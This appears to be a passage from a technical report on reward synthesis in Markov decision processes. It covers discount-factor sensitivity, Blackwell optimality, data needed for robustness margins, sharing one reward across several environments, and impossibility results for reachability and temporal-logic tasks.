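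A designer can compute exactly which discount factors satisfy the task's constraints, even in fairly large environments. Values are ratios of polynomials in γ, so the gap between two policies can change sign only at the roots of a polynomial, whose degree is at most 2|S| − 1 in an environment with |S| states. A task made up of strict constraints therefore holds on finitely many intervals of γ. With ten states, four actions and one acceptable policy, the designer has 30 polynomials to check, each with at most 19 roots. The check is even simpler for trajectory orderings, because their returns are polynomials in γ.

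The discount factors at which a reward satisfies a task may form more than one interval, so success at two values does not guarantee success between them. Suppose route X gives rewards of 0.48, −0.7 and 1 over three steps, and route Y gives 0, 0.7 and 0. X's discounted return exceeds Y's by 0.48 − 1.4γ + γ², which equals (γ − 0.6)(γ − 0.8). A task that requires X is therefore satisfied at γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 but not at γ = 0.7.

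Operations researchers worked on this problem decades ago because they often did not know the discount factor. Smallwood (1966), in *Optimum Policy Regions for Markov Processes with Discounting*, showed how to find the discount factor at which two policies are equally good, and extended the method to map the optimal policy over any range of γ. Hordijk, Dekker and Kallenberg (1985), in *Sensitivity-Analysis in Discounted Markovian Decision Problems*, covered the whole range up to 1 with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, using ratios of polynomials in place of ordinary numbers. Their procedure starts at γ = 0, where the best policy takes the largest immediate reward in every state. It then finds the next discount factor at which a different action becomes better, switches to that action, and repeats.

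They applied it to a taxicab problem with three states and two actions in each. The optimal policy changes when the discount factor γ is about 0.14, 0.52 and 0.79. In the second state, the first action gives a reward of 16 and the second gives 15, but the second returns the cab to this high-reward state with probability 7/8, while the first always takes it elsewhere. Once γ exceeds 0.14, returning is worth more than the extra 1. Above 0.79, the second action is best in all three states. These rewards therefore satisfy a task that requires the first action in every state only when γ is below 0.14, and one that requires the second action in every state only when γ is above 0.79.

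The last interval always extends to 1. The statistician David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite environment with a fixed reward has a policy that is optimal at every discount factor close enough to 1, now called a Blackwell optimal policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that above some threshold below 1, which they call the Blackwell discount factor, every optimal policy is also Blackwell optimal. A task that names the acceptable policies therefore stops switching between success and failure at some discount factor below 1, and the designer can find out which outcome applies by solving the environment once above the threshold. For the near/far reward with N = 0.54, the threshold is 0.675, and the task succeeds above it.

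The threshold can be extremely close to 1. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) gives examples with n states where the threshold's distance from 1 is of the order of 1/2^(n/3), or roughly one in a million for 60 states. The existing upper bounds on the threshold assume whole-number rewards of limited size and transition probabilities with a known common denominator, but the solver that synthesises a reward may return any real numbers. In the near/far example, the threshold at A is 0.99875 when N = 0.799, and it approaches 1 as N rises towards 0.8.

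When T is uncertain, the designer may judge each policy by its worst value over a set of possible transition probabilities. That worst value need not be a ratio of polynomials in γ. Wang, Velasquez and colleagues (2023) note in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* that the classical proof then fails and that a Blackwell optimal policy may not exist. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that a threshold still exists if the sets have flat sides and are chosen separately for each state and action. Limits on the L1 error of each row produce such sets.

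### How many observations a margin requires

Designers usually estimate transition probabilities from data. If they try an action n times and record how often it succeeds, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the observed frequency is off by t or more to 2·exp(−2nt²). Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives

n = ln(40) / (2t²)

The near/far reward's true tolerance is t = 0.1, which requires 185 trials. The general bound guarantees a tolerance of only t = 0.0005, which requires about 7.4 million trials, so a designer who relied on it would collect about 40,000 times as much data as the task needs.

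The estimates at both decision points have to be right at once, so each needs 97.5% confidence, which takes 220 trials per point. The tolerance also depends on the estimates themselves. If they had been only 0.1 apart instead of 0.2, the best reward would tolerate an error of 0.05 at each point, and each estimate would need about four times as many trials.

Rows with many possible next states need more data. A row's total variation distance, which is half its L1 error, is the largest error in the probability of any group of next states. For one row with ten possible next states, applying Hoeffding's inequality to every group gives 497 trials for a distance of 0.1. Covering all 40 rows of a ten-state, four-action environment at once takes 681 trials per row. The number of trials grows slowly with the number of rows and quickly with the precision required.

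The identity again allows a less demanding approach, because it contains only the expected value of the next state, which is one number per row. Jiang and colleagues apply Hoeffding's inequality directly to that number, which avoids counting groups of next states but requires the bound to hold for every policy that might turn out to be optimal.

Cautious planners can also use such confidence limits. In *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty*, Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues (2025) let every row differ from its estimate by up to a fixed total variation distance and choose actions for the worst case within that distance. They suggest setting the distance from confidence intervals or domain knowledge. Such an agent maximises worst-case value rather than the value the designer assumed, so the margins computed for an ordinary agent do not apply to it.

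### Agents that plan with a smaller discount factor

Even if the designer measures everything correctly, the agent may use a different γ on purpose, because planning far ahead takes more computation and can produce worse policies when the agent's model comes from limited data. Jiang and colleagues compare this with overfitting, where a flexible model fits the noise in a small sample. For a fixed reward, they count the policies that could be optimal under some transition probabilities. At γ = 0 there is only one, provided each state has a single action with the highest immediate reward. The set never shrinks as γ rises, and for γ close enough to 1 it generally contains at least |A| to the power |S| − 2 policies, almost all there are. A small γ therefore limits the number of wrong policies that the planner could choose because of errors in the estimated model.

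Write γ₀ for the discount factor that defines success and γ for the one the agent plans with, and let rewards lie between 0 and Rmax. With n samples of every state and action, they prove that the agent's loss in value is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

Rmax(γ₀ − γ)/((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)) + (2Rmax/(1 − γ)²)·√(ln(2|S||A|K/δ)/(2n))

where K is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The first term is the cost of short-sightedness and the second is the cost of a poor model. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 divides the factor 1/(1 − γ)² by 100 but raises the first term from zero to 90Rmax, when no policy can be worth more than 100Rmax. The formula explains the trade-off better than it predicts actual losses.

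In experiments on 1,000 random environments with ten states and two actions, success was measured with a discount factor of 0.99. For agents that had seen 5 to 50 short trajectories, however, the best discount factor for planning averaged only between about 0.4 and 0.65, rising with the amount of data. The near/far reward fails when γ is below 0.675, so an agent that chooses γ this way might fail at the task early on and succeed later, with no change to the reward or the environment. The designer could not simply synthesise the reward for the agent's γ, because the best γ depends on data the agent has yet to collect.

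Later work supports the main finding. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that the set of possibly optimal policies appears to grow gradually with γ, which makes γ a practical way to control the set's size. In *POMRL* (2022), an agent with prior knowledge of the transitions does best with a longer planning horizon.

If every unacceptable policy is worth at least ε less than the acceptable ones, an agent that loses less than ε in value from the start state must be following an acceptable policy. This holds whether the loss comes from a smaller γ, a poor model, an imperfect search or anything else.

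The overfitting argument assumes that the reward stays fixed while the estimated transitions vary, and a synthesised reward violates this assumption. Jiang and colleagues note that if the reward may change with the transitions, every policy can be optimal at every γ. If the designer fits the reward to an estimated model and the agent plans in that same model with the designer's γ, the agent chooses an acceptable policy by construction, however inaccurate the model is. Lowering γ cannot improve on that and may lead the agent to choose an unacceptable policy. The argument for a smaller γ applies when the agent builds its own model of the environment.

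Lowering γ does no damage as long as it stays within an interval where the task holds. This includes the case where the model is exact and the agent lowers γ only to save computation. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, looks for features of the rewards and transitions that limit the loss in that case. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) refines one of their measures so that it is zero when γ is above the Blackwell discount factor.

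Some learning algorithms work with only a limited range of discount factors (γ). *Reward Tweaking* (2020) reports that TD3, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, failed on a fixed-length task once γ exceeded 0.99. The paper proposes learning a new reward suited to the lower γ, which raised the average score at 0.99 from about 3,200 to 3,400. Learning that reward became harder as γ fell.

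Elsewhere the smaller γ is part of the objective. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses discounting to shorten the reasoning of language models. The model earns a reward only when it finishes with a correct answer, so without discounting a long correct response is worth as much as a short one. With γ slightly below 1, the best policies are those that give the shortest responses on average among the policies that maximise accuracy. This preference for short responses comes from the discount factor and not the reward, so setting γ to 1 would remove it.

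An agent may not have a single discount factor or planning horizon. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes an agent that learns how quickly its model's errors accumulate around each state and plans fewer steps ahead where they accumulate faster. The linear program allows only one γ, and a bound on |γ − γ'| does not cover an agent whose horizon varies by state.

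## One reward for several environments

A margin protects a reward against small errors in the model of a single environment. Some designers instead know several environments in which the agent will work, such as two warehouses with different stock levels, and want one reward function for all of them.

Abel and colleagues prove that the linear program can find one reward for several environments, provided the environments share their states and actions. The designer computes occupancies in each environment and combines the usual constraints from all of them into one program with a single unknown R and a single ε. For a set of acceptable policies, the fringe is the same in every environment. The combined program is as long as the separate programs together, so the running time stays polynomial. It returns a reward that realises the task in every environment, or correctly reports that none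 exists.

### Pooling two warehouses

In the near/far example, the robot should choose far at A, where the chance p of finding the better part is 0.9, and near at B, where p is 0.7. At γ = 0.9, the best reward was N = 0.54, F = 1 and D = −1, with a margin of 0.18.

Now add a second warehouse, where p is 0.75 at A and 0.5 at B, and keep the same task. The old reward fails there, because far is worth only 0.45 at A and near is worth 0.54. Pooling adds two constraints:

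far at A: 0.675F + 0.225D − N ≥ ε

near at B: N − 0.45F − 0.45D ≥ ε

The first of these constraints conflicts most with the one at B in the first warehouse, N − 0.63F − 0.27D ≥ ε. Adding the two gives 0.045(F − D) ≥ 2ε, so the margin cannot exceed 0.045. The reward N = 0.405, F = 1 and D = −1 achieves this maximum. Separately, the first warehouse allows a margin of 0.18 and the second allows 0.225, so the shared margin is a quarter of the smaller one. The robot now switches to far at p = 0.725, and an error of 0.025 in either of the two probabilities closest to this threshold is enough to break the task.

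A third warehouse has p = 0.65 at A and p = 0.5 at B. On its own, it allows a margin of 0.135, but no reward works in both the first and the third warehouse. The robot would have to choose far when p is 0.65 and near when p is 0.7, which requires F to be less than D, while the first warehouse requires F to be greater than D.

The pooled environments can also differ only in their discount factor. Suppose the reward for the first warehouse must work at both γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.6. The best shared reward is N = 0.086, F = 0.429 and D = −1, with a margin of 0.086. That is less than half the original margin, but the task holds whenever γ is above 0.3, whereas the reward fitted at γ = 0.9 alone fails below 0.675. A designer who expects engineers to lower γ can therefore make the reward tolerate much larger reductions by adding a second discount factor to the program.

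### Environments that cannot share a reward

A task may be realisable in each of several environments separately without any single reward realising it in all of them. The first and third warehouses are an example, and Abel and colleagues prove this with a different pair of environments.

Their two environments share a start state s₀ and two further states, s₁ and s₂. From s₀, either action leads to s₁ or s₂ with equal probability. In the first environment, taking a₁ in s₁ or s₂ keeps the agent there, and taking a₂ moves it to the other state. In the second environment, these effects are swapped. The acceptable policies are the two that take a₁ in s₁ and a₂ in s₂, with either action in s₀.

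In the first environment, acceptable policies end up in s₁ and stay there, so a reward of 1 in s₁ and −1 in s₂ realises the task. In the second environment, the same policies end up in s₂, so the designer needs the opposite reward. With γ = 0.95 and a reward of 0 in s₀, the acceptable policies have a value of 18.05 under the first reward in the first environment, but −18.05 under the same reward in the second, which is the lowest value any policy can have.

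Abel and colleagues take this to mean that the designer must know precisely which environment the agent will inhabit. The theorem shows only that, for some tasks and some sets of environments, no single reward works in every environment. The first and second warehouses can share a reward, so the designer doesn't need to know which of the two the robot will work in.

The proof also assumes that rewards depend only on the state. Abel and colleagues suspect, but do not prove, that similar cases exist when rewards may also depend on the action or the next state. Their own pair of environments is not such a case, because a reward of 1 for a₁ in s₁, for a₂ in s₂ and for either action in s₀, with 0 for everything else, realises the task in both.

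### Paying for permitted actions

That reward is an allowed-action reward, which gives 1 for every permitted action and 0 for every other. The following argument about when such a reward works and the counterexamples after it are original to this report. The argument concerns sets of acceptable policies that must all have exactly equal value.

Suppose some reward realises the task in an environment where the agent reaches every state under every policy. Write V\*(s) for the best achievable value from state s, and Q\*(s, a) for the value of taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards. The value that a policy π loses relative to the optimum is

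V\*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = Σ_{s,a} ρ^π(s, a) [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

No term in the sum is negative, so π is optimal exactly when it takes an optimal action in every state it reaches. It reaches every state, so the optimal policies are all the combinations of one optimal action per state. The acceptable policies are the optimal ones, so the task must be expressible as a list of permitted actions for each state.

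Under the allowed-action reward for such a task, a policy is worth 1/(1 − γ) minus the discounted number of forbidden actions it takes, whatever T and γ are. All acceptable policies therefore tie for the maximum. An unacceptable policy earns less if it ever reaches a state where it takes a forbidden action. This always happens if the agent reaches every state under every policy, so the reward realises the task for every T that meets this condition and every γ between 0 and 1.

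The allowed-action reward fails when an unacceptable policy never reaches the states where it would take a forbidden action, because that policy then has the same value as the acceptable ones. Replacing the forbidden actions with permitted ones in those unreached states gives an acceptable policy with the same occupancy, and therefore the same value under every reward, so every other reward fails too. For tasks defined by permitted actions, the allowed-action reward therefore works in every environment where some reward works.

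Abel and colleagues showed that choosing T or γ along with the reward does not make the task of using each action in exactly one of two states expressible. The same reasoning extends this result to choosing T and γ together. The task cannot be a list of permitted actions, because permitting both actions in both states would also accept the policies that use the same action in both states. So no reward works if the agent always reaches both states. If one of the actions in the first state prevents the agent from reaching the second, the two policies that start with that action have identical occupancies, so no reward can distinguish them, although the task accepts only one.

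The allowed-action reward is robust because it contains nothing about the environment, but this is also its main drawback. The reward only restates the policy, so the designer has to work out the right actions for every state in advance, and the agent cannot improve on them. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar objection to defining goals as policies, saying that this "deflates the role that computation performs", since the agent merely executes the policy it was given. The reward also ranks imperfect policies by how often they take forbidden actions, regardless of how harmful those actions are.

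### When some policies miss some states

Without the condition that every policy reaches every state, the suspicion of Abel and colleagues turns out to be correct even for sets of acceptable policies. Take two states, x and y, with two actions in each. Every policy is acceptable except the one that takes action 2 in both. Consider three environments:

- In the first, the agent starts in x. Action 1 ends the run and action 2 leads to y, where either action ends the run.
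- The second is the same, except that action 2 in x leads to y only half the time and otherwise ends the run.
- In the third, the agent starts in y. Action 1 ends the run and action 2 leads to x, where either action ends the run.

Let the reward after the end be 0 (another constant would not change the conclusion). Each environment has a reward of its own. In the first two, a penalty of 1 for action 2 in y is enough, and in the third a penalty of 1 for action 2 in x does the job. To share a reward, all three need

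R(x, 1) = R(x, 2) + γR(y, 1)

R(x, 1) = R(x, 2) + ½γR(y, 1)

R(x, 1) > R(x, 2)

The two equalities are the ties required in the first two environments. They both hold only if R(y, 1) is 0, but then R(x, 1) equals R(x, 2), which contradicts the inequality from the third environment. Letting the reward depend on the next state leads to the same contradiction, because the ties then force both actions in x to earn the same reward whenever they end the run, as they both do in the third environment.

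### Policy orderings

For policy orderings, sharing a reward can fail even if the agent reaches every state under every policy. Suppose an agent arrives at one of three decision states with probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃, chooses one of two actions there, and the run ends. We can write each policy as the set of states in which it takes action 1, so {2,3} takes action 1 in states 2 and 3 and action 2 in state 1. The task requires {2,3} to be better than {1}, and {1} better than both {2} and {3}.

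Let gᵢ be the reward for action 1 minus the reward for action 2 in state i. The value of a policy is the sum of qᵢgᵢ over the states in its set, up to a constant and a factor of γ that are the same for every policy. The table compares two environments, with q = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and q = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), under two choices of g.

| Gaps | Environment | {1} | {2} and {3} | {2,3} | Task holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
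| (3, 2, 2) | equal q | 1 | 0.67 each | 1.33 | yes |
| (3, 2, 2) | unequal q | 1.8 | 0.4 each | 0.8 | no |
| (1, 2, 2) | equal q | 0.33 | 0.67 each | 1.33 | no |
| (1, 2, 2) | unequal q | 0.6 | 0.4 each | 0.8 | yes |

No other gaps work in both environments. The first requires g₁ to be greater than both g₂ and g₃, so 2g₁ > g₂ + g₃. It also requires g₂ + g₃ > g₁, and together these make g₁ positive. The second requires 0.2(g₂ + g₃) > 0.6g₁, or g₂ + g₃ > 3g₁. Satisfying both environments would therefore require 2g₁ > 3g₁, which is impossible when g₁ is positive. Letting rewards depend on the next state doesn't change this, because every decision leads straight to the end.

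The environments have to differ by a fair amount before they can no longer share a reward. If the second and third states stay equally likely while the probability of the first rises from 1/3, the two environments can still share a reward until that probability reaches 1/2.

A change of environment can also make an ordering impossible outright. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) examines an environment with two states and two actions, in which action 0 leads to state 0 and action 1 to state 1, the agent starts in either state with equal probability, and γ is 0.5. Of the 24 strict orderings of its four deterministic policies, a reward can produce only 12. One policy in this environment always stays where it is and another always switches. Working out the occupancies shows that every reward satisfies

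V(always 0) + V(always 1) = (1 + γ)V(stay) + (1 − γ)V(switch)

Swapping the effects of the two actions, as in the pair of environments used by Abel and colleagues, turns the staying policy into the switching one and vice versa. Their coefficients also swap, so four of the 12 orderings become impossible and four others become possible. Only the eight orderings possible in both environments are candidates for a shared reward.

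### How many environments it takes to fail

Every constraint of a task is linear in the reward, so if two rewards satisfy all the constraints in an environment, any weighted average of them does too. The rewards that realise a task in one environment therefore form a convex set, and a shared reward is one that belongs to every environment's set.

Helly's theorem is the standard result that if finitely many convex sets in d dimensions have no point in common, then some d + 1 or fewer of them also have no point in common. When the theorem is applied to rewards, d is the number of reward values the designer can choose. The near/far example has three, so if a finite collection of warehouses has no shared reward, at most four of them are enough to show it. With ten states, four actions and rewards on state-action pairs, d is 40, so at most 41 environments are enough to show it, even if the collection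 has thousands.

Designers can find out whether a reward exists by solving the pooled program, without searching for these groups. The theorem is more useful if none exists, because it guarantees a short list of environments that explain the failure. Designers can then change the task in those environments or write a separate reward for one of them.

For tasks made up of strict comparisons, including the range version of a set of acceptable policies, Miura's convex-hull condition for one environment can be extended to several. For every comparison, we subtract the worse policy's occupancy from the better one's, then pool the resulting vectors across environments. A shared reward exists exactly when no weighted average of these vectors is zero. When some average is zero, the vectors with positive weights identify a set of constraints that contradict each other.

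Testing environments in pairs is not enough to show that they can all share a reward. The three decision states from before give a counterexample under the range version, when the acceptable policies are those that take action 1 in at least two of the states. In each of three environments, a different state has probability 0.6 and the other two have 0.2 each. Any two of these environments can share a reward. Gaps of 1, 1 and 3 work for the two environments where the first or second state is the most likely, and the other pairs follow by symmetry.

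All three together cannot. When the first state is the likely one, {2,3} must beat {1}, which requires g₂ + g₃ > 3g₁. The other environments give the same inequality with the states exchanged, and adding the three inequalities gives

2(g₁ + g₂ + g₃) > 3(g₁ + g₂ + g₃)

This requires a negative total, but every gap must be positive because adding action 1 in a second state turns an unacceptable policy into an acceptable one. Likewise, any two of the environments with states x and y can share a reward, but all three together cannot.

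For the near/far task at a fixed γ, checking environments in pairs is enough to tell whether one reward works for all of them. A reward on outcomes gives the robot a single threshold for p, and two environments rule out every threshold if their values of p are in the wrong order for the choices the task requires.

### Infinite families

If the designer knows only that a transition probability lies in some range (called an uncertainty set in robust planning), the family of environments is infinite and Helly's theorem can fail. For example, the family could contain one warehouse for every whole number n from 4 upwards, with p = 0.7 at B and p = 0.7 + 1/n at A. Any finite number of these warehouses can share a reward, because the threshold can lie between 0.7 and the lowest probability at A, but no threshold works for all of them, because the probabilities at A come arbitrarily close to 0.7.

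The shared margin for the warehouses up to number n is 0.9/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Setting a minimum margin in advance removes this difficulty. For example, if rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and satisfy every strict constraint by at least 0.01, the set of suitable rewards for each environment is closed and bounded as well as convex. Helly's theorem then also holds for infinite families, so if every d + 1 environments share a reward with that margin, the whole family does too. With a minimum of 0.01, warehouses 4 to 90 can share a reward, but warehouses 4 to 91 cannot.

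Exact ties are harder to maintain over a range of environments. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers rewards on states, where a policy affects its value only through the transitions it causes. For any two policies, the environments in which they have equal values form a set of measure zero, so an environment drawn at random from a continuous range would almost never be one of them. Constant rewards are an exception. The task in the swapped-actions pair has two acceptable policies, which tie only because the two actions in s₀ have identical effects. If one action led to s₁ with probability 0.51 and the other with 0.5, the reward of 1 in s₁ and −1 in s₂ would break the tie, but the allowed-action reward would preserve it because it is given for the actions themselves.

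### Stating the task as a preference over outcomes

The designer of the first and third warehouses asks the robot to make a trip with a 65% chance of success and to refuse one with a 70% chance. Perhaps A and B differ in a way the model leaves out, such as a busy aisle on the way from B. If so, the outcomes at the two points need separate rewards. Or perhaps the designer wants a rule, such as "choose far if p is above 0.8". In that case the list of acceptable policies should change from one warehouse to the next, and the original reward with N = 0.54 already gives the right behaviour in every warehouse at γ = 0.9. The demand for the same policy everywhere prevents the warehouses from sharing a reward.

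Bowling and colleagues start from goals of this second kind. They define a goal as a preference over probability distributions of histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. The definition does not mention the environment, which only determines which distributions the agent can bring about. Their main theorem says that a reward function and a discount function represent such a preference exactly when it satisfies five axioms. The first four are the classical axioms of expected utility:

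- completeness: the designer can compare any two distributions
- transitivity: the preferences contain no cycles
- independence: mixing two options with the same third option does not reverse the preference between them
- continuity: if one option lies between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it

The fifth axiom concerns time. If t is a single step and A and B are two continuations, the preference for "t then A" over "t then B" must be γ(t) times as strong as the preference for A over B. The utility of a history then obeys

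u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t), between 0 and 1, may differ from step to step.

A reward derived in this way is valid in every environment with the same observations and actions. For the near/far threshold, for example, the designer has to judge that the nearby part is exactly as good as a trip with an 80% chance of success. A list of acceptable policies in one warehouse shows only that the break-even point lies between 70% and 90%, and the solver picks the middle.

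The theorem also helps interpret some failures of the pooled program. If all the designer's rankings came from one preference that satisfied the axioms with the assumed discount factor, a shared reward would exist. No shared reward exists for the two environments with three decision states, so no such preference could produce the rankings in both. Bowling and colleagues similarly show that the task of using each action in exactly one state violates their fifth axiom, because the better action in the second state depends on what the agent did in the first.

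The discount function is part of the preference in this theory, so the result does not cover changes to γ. At γ = 0.6, a robot using the reward with N = 0.54 chooses far only if p is above 0.95.

Some goals depend on the environment in a way that no preference over histories can capture. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". They write such a task as a reward R(s, a, T), where T is the transition probabilities. In any single environment, T is fixed, so an ordinary reward that depends only on s and a can express the task. They also prove that no ordinary reward orders the policies correctly under every T unless the task is "vacuous", which they define as a task for which some ordinary reward does so. This result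 therefore follows directly from the definition and does not help a designer tell which tasks are vacuous. Their practical point is more informative. Writing the ordinary reward for one environment means listing every state from which the agent can return, which requires detailed knowledge of that environment.

### Learning one reward from several environments

Researchers who infer rewards from human behaviour also pool environments, but they assume that a true reward exists and is the same everywhere, so a shared reward is guaranteed and the difficulty is identifying it. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) gives the example of an expert who walks to the nearest of three goal squares in a maze. Watching the expert in one maze, however many times, reveals only one goal. The paper's algorithm chooses three mazes in turn and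 finds all three goals and most of the lava squares that the expert avoids.

The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards. For each environment, it considers the policy with the smallest expected loss of value under this distribution, and it picks the environment where that loss is largest. If the loss is zero in every environment, the average reward under the distribution provably leads to an optimal policy in all of them. This is because value is linear in the reward, so a policy's value under the average reward is the average of its values under the individual rewards. Zero expected loss means that some policy is optimal under every remaining reward, so any policy that is optimal under the average reward must be too.

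*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that the choice of environment affects reward learning even with unlimited feedback. In one example, a reward learned in one environment transfers to a second, but a reward learned only in the second can fail in the first. Transfer depends on which reward features can be distinguished using the trajectories possible in the training environment. A test on 200 random layouts found the same dependence on layout.

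Each additional environment helps a learner by ruling out wrong rewards. In reward synthesis, it also removes candidates, but there is no true reward to guarantee that any will remain. The designer can therefore end up with a smaller margin or no reward at all.

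## Impossibility results for reachability and temporal-logic tasks

The tasks so far have named particular policies or trajectories. A designer can instead describe what should happen over a whole run, such as "reach the goal with the highest possible probability", and leave the agent to find the policy that makes it most likely. The designer can state this task without knowing T or γ, and would like a reward that also works for any T and γ. No discounted reward can do this, even for a single goal in an environment with four states.

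### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for such tasks. The designer labels each state with simple facts, such as "goal" or "upright", and combines the labels using "and", "or", "not" and four words about time: next, always, eventually and until. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, write several standard test problems this way:

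- driving a car up a hill: eventually at the top
- balancing a pole on a cart: always not fallen
- swinging up a pendulum: eventually always upright
- driving a taxi: eventually the passenger is aboard, and from then on eventually delivered

Every infinite run either satisfies a formula or violates it, and a policy's score is the probability that its run satisfies the formula. Tasks of the form "eventually goal" are called reachability tasks, and those of the form "always safe" are called safety tasks. In a reachability task, reaching the goal after five million steps counts as much as reaching it after five. Discounting makes a reward count for less the later it arrives, and most of the difficulties below come from this mismatch.

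### A slow action and a fast one

The following example is not from a published source. An agent must commit to one of two actions. The slow action reaches the goal with probability q at each step and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The fast action reaches the goal immediately with probability 0.9 and otherwise traps the agent in a pit permanently. The slow action is the right choice for any q above zero, however small, because it eventually reaches the goal with probability 1. If q is zero, the slow action never reaches the goal, so the fast action is right.

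Suppose the reward is 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise. The fast action is worth 0.9. The value V of the slow action satisfies V = q + (1 − q)γV, which gives q/(1 − γ(1 − q)). The slow action therefore wins only if

q > 0.9(1 − γ)/(1 − 0.9γ)

| γ | Smallest q at which the agent chooses correctly | Average wait at that q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.474 | 2 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.083 | 12 steps |
| 0.999 | 0.0089 | 112 steps |

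The threshold is positive for every γ below 1, so no fixed γ works for every q, but a designer who knows q can always find a γ that works for it. At q = 0.01, for example, γ must be above about 0.9989, the Blackwell discount factor for that q. This factor approaches 1 as q shrinks.

Adding a penalty of 9 for falling into the pit can help. The fast action then has a value of exactly 0, so the slow action is better for every positive q and every positive γ. But this reward fails at q = 0, where waiting forever also has a value of 0 and ties with the fast action. A larger penalty makes the agent prefer waiting forever to a 90% chance of success. With a smaller penalty, the fast action has a positive value, which exceeds the slow action's value when q is small enough.

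No other choice of rewards avoids this problem. Under any bounded reward and any γ below 1, the value of the slow action changes continuously with q, but the probability that it ever leads to arrival jumps from 0 to 1 once q is above 0. The reward must make the fast action strictly better at q = 0. By continuity, the fast action is still better at some small positive q, where the task requires the slow one.

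### One reward for all transition probabilities

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove a general theorem along these lines in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*. They first define a faithful translation, which takes the states, actions, start state, labels and task as inputs, but not the transition dynamics T, and returns a reward and a discount factor. The translation preserves optimality if, for every possible T, every policy that is optimal under the reward is also optimal for the task. This requirement is weak in one respect, because it does not restrict how the reward ranks suboptimal policies.

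They prove that no such translation to discounted rewards exists for reachability, even if the rewards have memory, as in reward machines, or depend on the agent's entire history. The proof uses an environment much like the slow/fast example, where one action leads straight to the goal and the other to a waiting state.

1. If the agent can never leave the waiting state, the reward must favour the direct action by some gap.
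2. Because of discounting, there is a step t after which all remaining rewards add up to less than half that gap.
3. Now let the agent leave the waiting state for the goal with a small probability, so small that the wait probably lasts beyond step t. Waiting now reaches the goal with probability 1, but its discounted value has barely changed.
4. Give the direct action a small chance of failure. It is now the worse choice for the task, but the reward still favours it.

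Alur and colleagues say that the proof is easy to adapt to safety tasks.

The theorem is that, for some set of states and actions, every choice of reward and γ fails under some T. Each T may still have a suitable reward of its own, as every q does in the slow/fast example. The theorem of Abel and colleagues about two environments that cannot share a reward is different because its task requires the same policies in both environments, whereas a reachability task can require different policies as T changes. An allowed-action reward doesn't help, because the required action can change with T and the designer doesn't know which one to permit.

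### Thresholds that depend on the environment

When T is known, suitable rewards exist for every LTL task. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) gives one construction, which covers a slightly larger class of tasks called omega-regular. The construction translates the task into an automaton, a small machine that reads the labels as the agent moves and tracks progress. A run satisfies the task if the automaton makes certain "accepting" moves infinitely often.

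Rewarding the agent for each accepting move can favor a worse policy. Hahn and colleagues compare a policy that guarantees an accepting move every ten steps with one that has a 50% chance of making an accepting move at every step and a 50% chance of making none. The first policy is better, but the second collects more reward on average. They also show that an earlier method, which took its rewards directly from a different type of automaton, can fail to find the best policy.

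In their own construction, the run ends with probability 1 − λ after each accepting move, and the agent maximises its chance of ending the run this way. A policy that makes accepting moves forever is certain to end the run eventually. According to Alur and colleagues' summary of the result, every T has a threshold below 1, and any λ above it gives an optimal policy for the task. The threshold depends on T, so in practice people pick a large default λ and hope it is large enough.

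A variant of the slow/fast example shows why no default is always safe. Suppose one route makes an accepting move at every step but also has a probability d per step of falling into a pit. In the long run the agent falls in, so this route always fails. A second route satisfies the task with probability 0.9. The first route exits before falling in with probability

(1 − λ)/(1 − λ + λd)

which must be below 0.9 for the agent to choose correctly. With d = 0.01 this requires λ above 0.917, and with d = 0.001 it requires λ above 0.991.

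Alur and colleagues describe a related method by Bozkurt and colleagues that uses two discount factors, a lower one in accepting states and a higher one elsewhere. It too works only above a threshold that depends on T. This limitation does not come from using two discount factors, because Alur and colleagues show how to replace several with one. They use the largest discount factor in every state and, where the original γ was smaller, add a probability of ending the run early that makes up the difference.

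### Why data cannot settle the choice

The designer could try to estimate T first and then choose γ or λ. In the slow/fast example, suppose 1,000 trials of the slow action never reach the goal. This always happens if q is zero, but it also happens about 90% of the time if q is 0.0001. The task requires opposite actions in these two cases.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL formula is learnable if and only if it is "finitary". A formula is learnable if some algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability in every environment, using a number of samples that depends only on the numbers of states and actions and the accuracy required, and not on the transition probabilities. It is finitary if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it. "Safe for the next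 100 steps" is finitary, but "always safe" and "eventually goal" are not.

The proof uses a pair of environments. In both, each action usually leaves the agent where it is. In the first environment, action a₁ reaches the goal with probability p and a₂ leads to a dead end with probability p. In the second, the actions are swapped. Until the agent sees one of these rare moves, it can only guess which environment it is in. To succeed with probability at least 1 − δ in both, a learner needs at least

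log(2δ)/log(1 − p)

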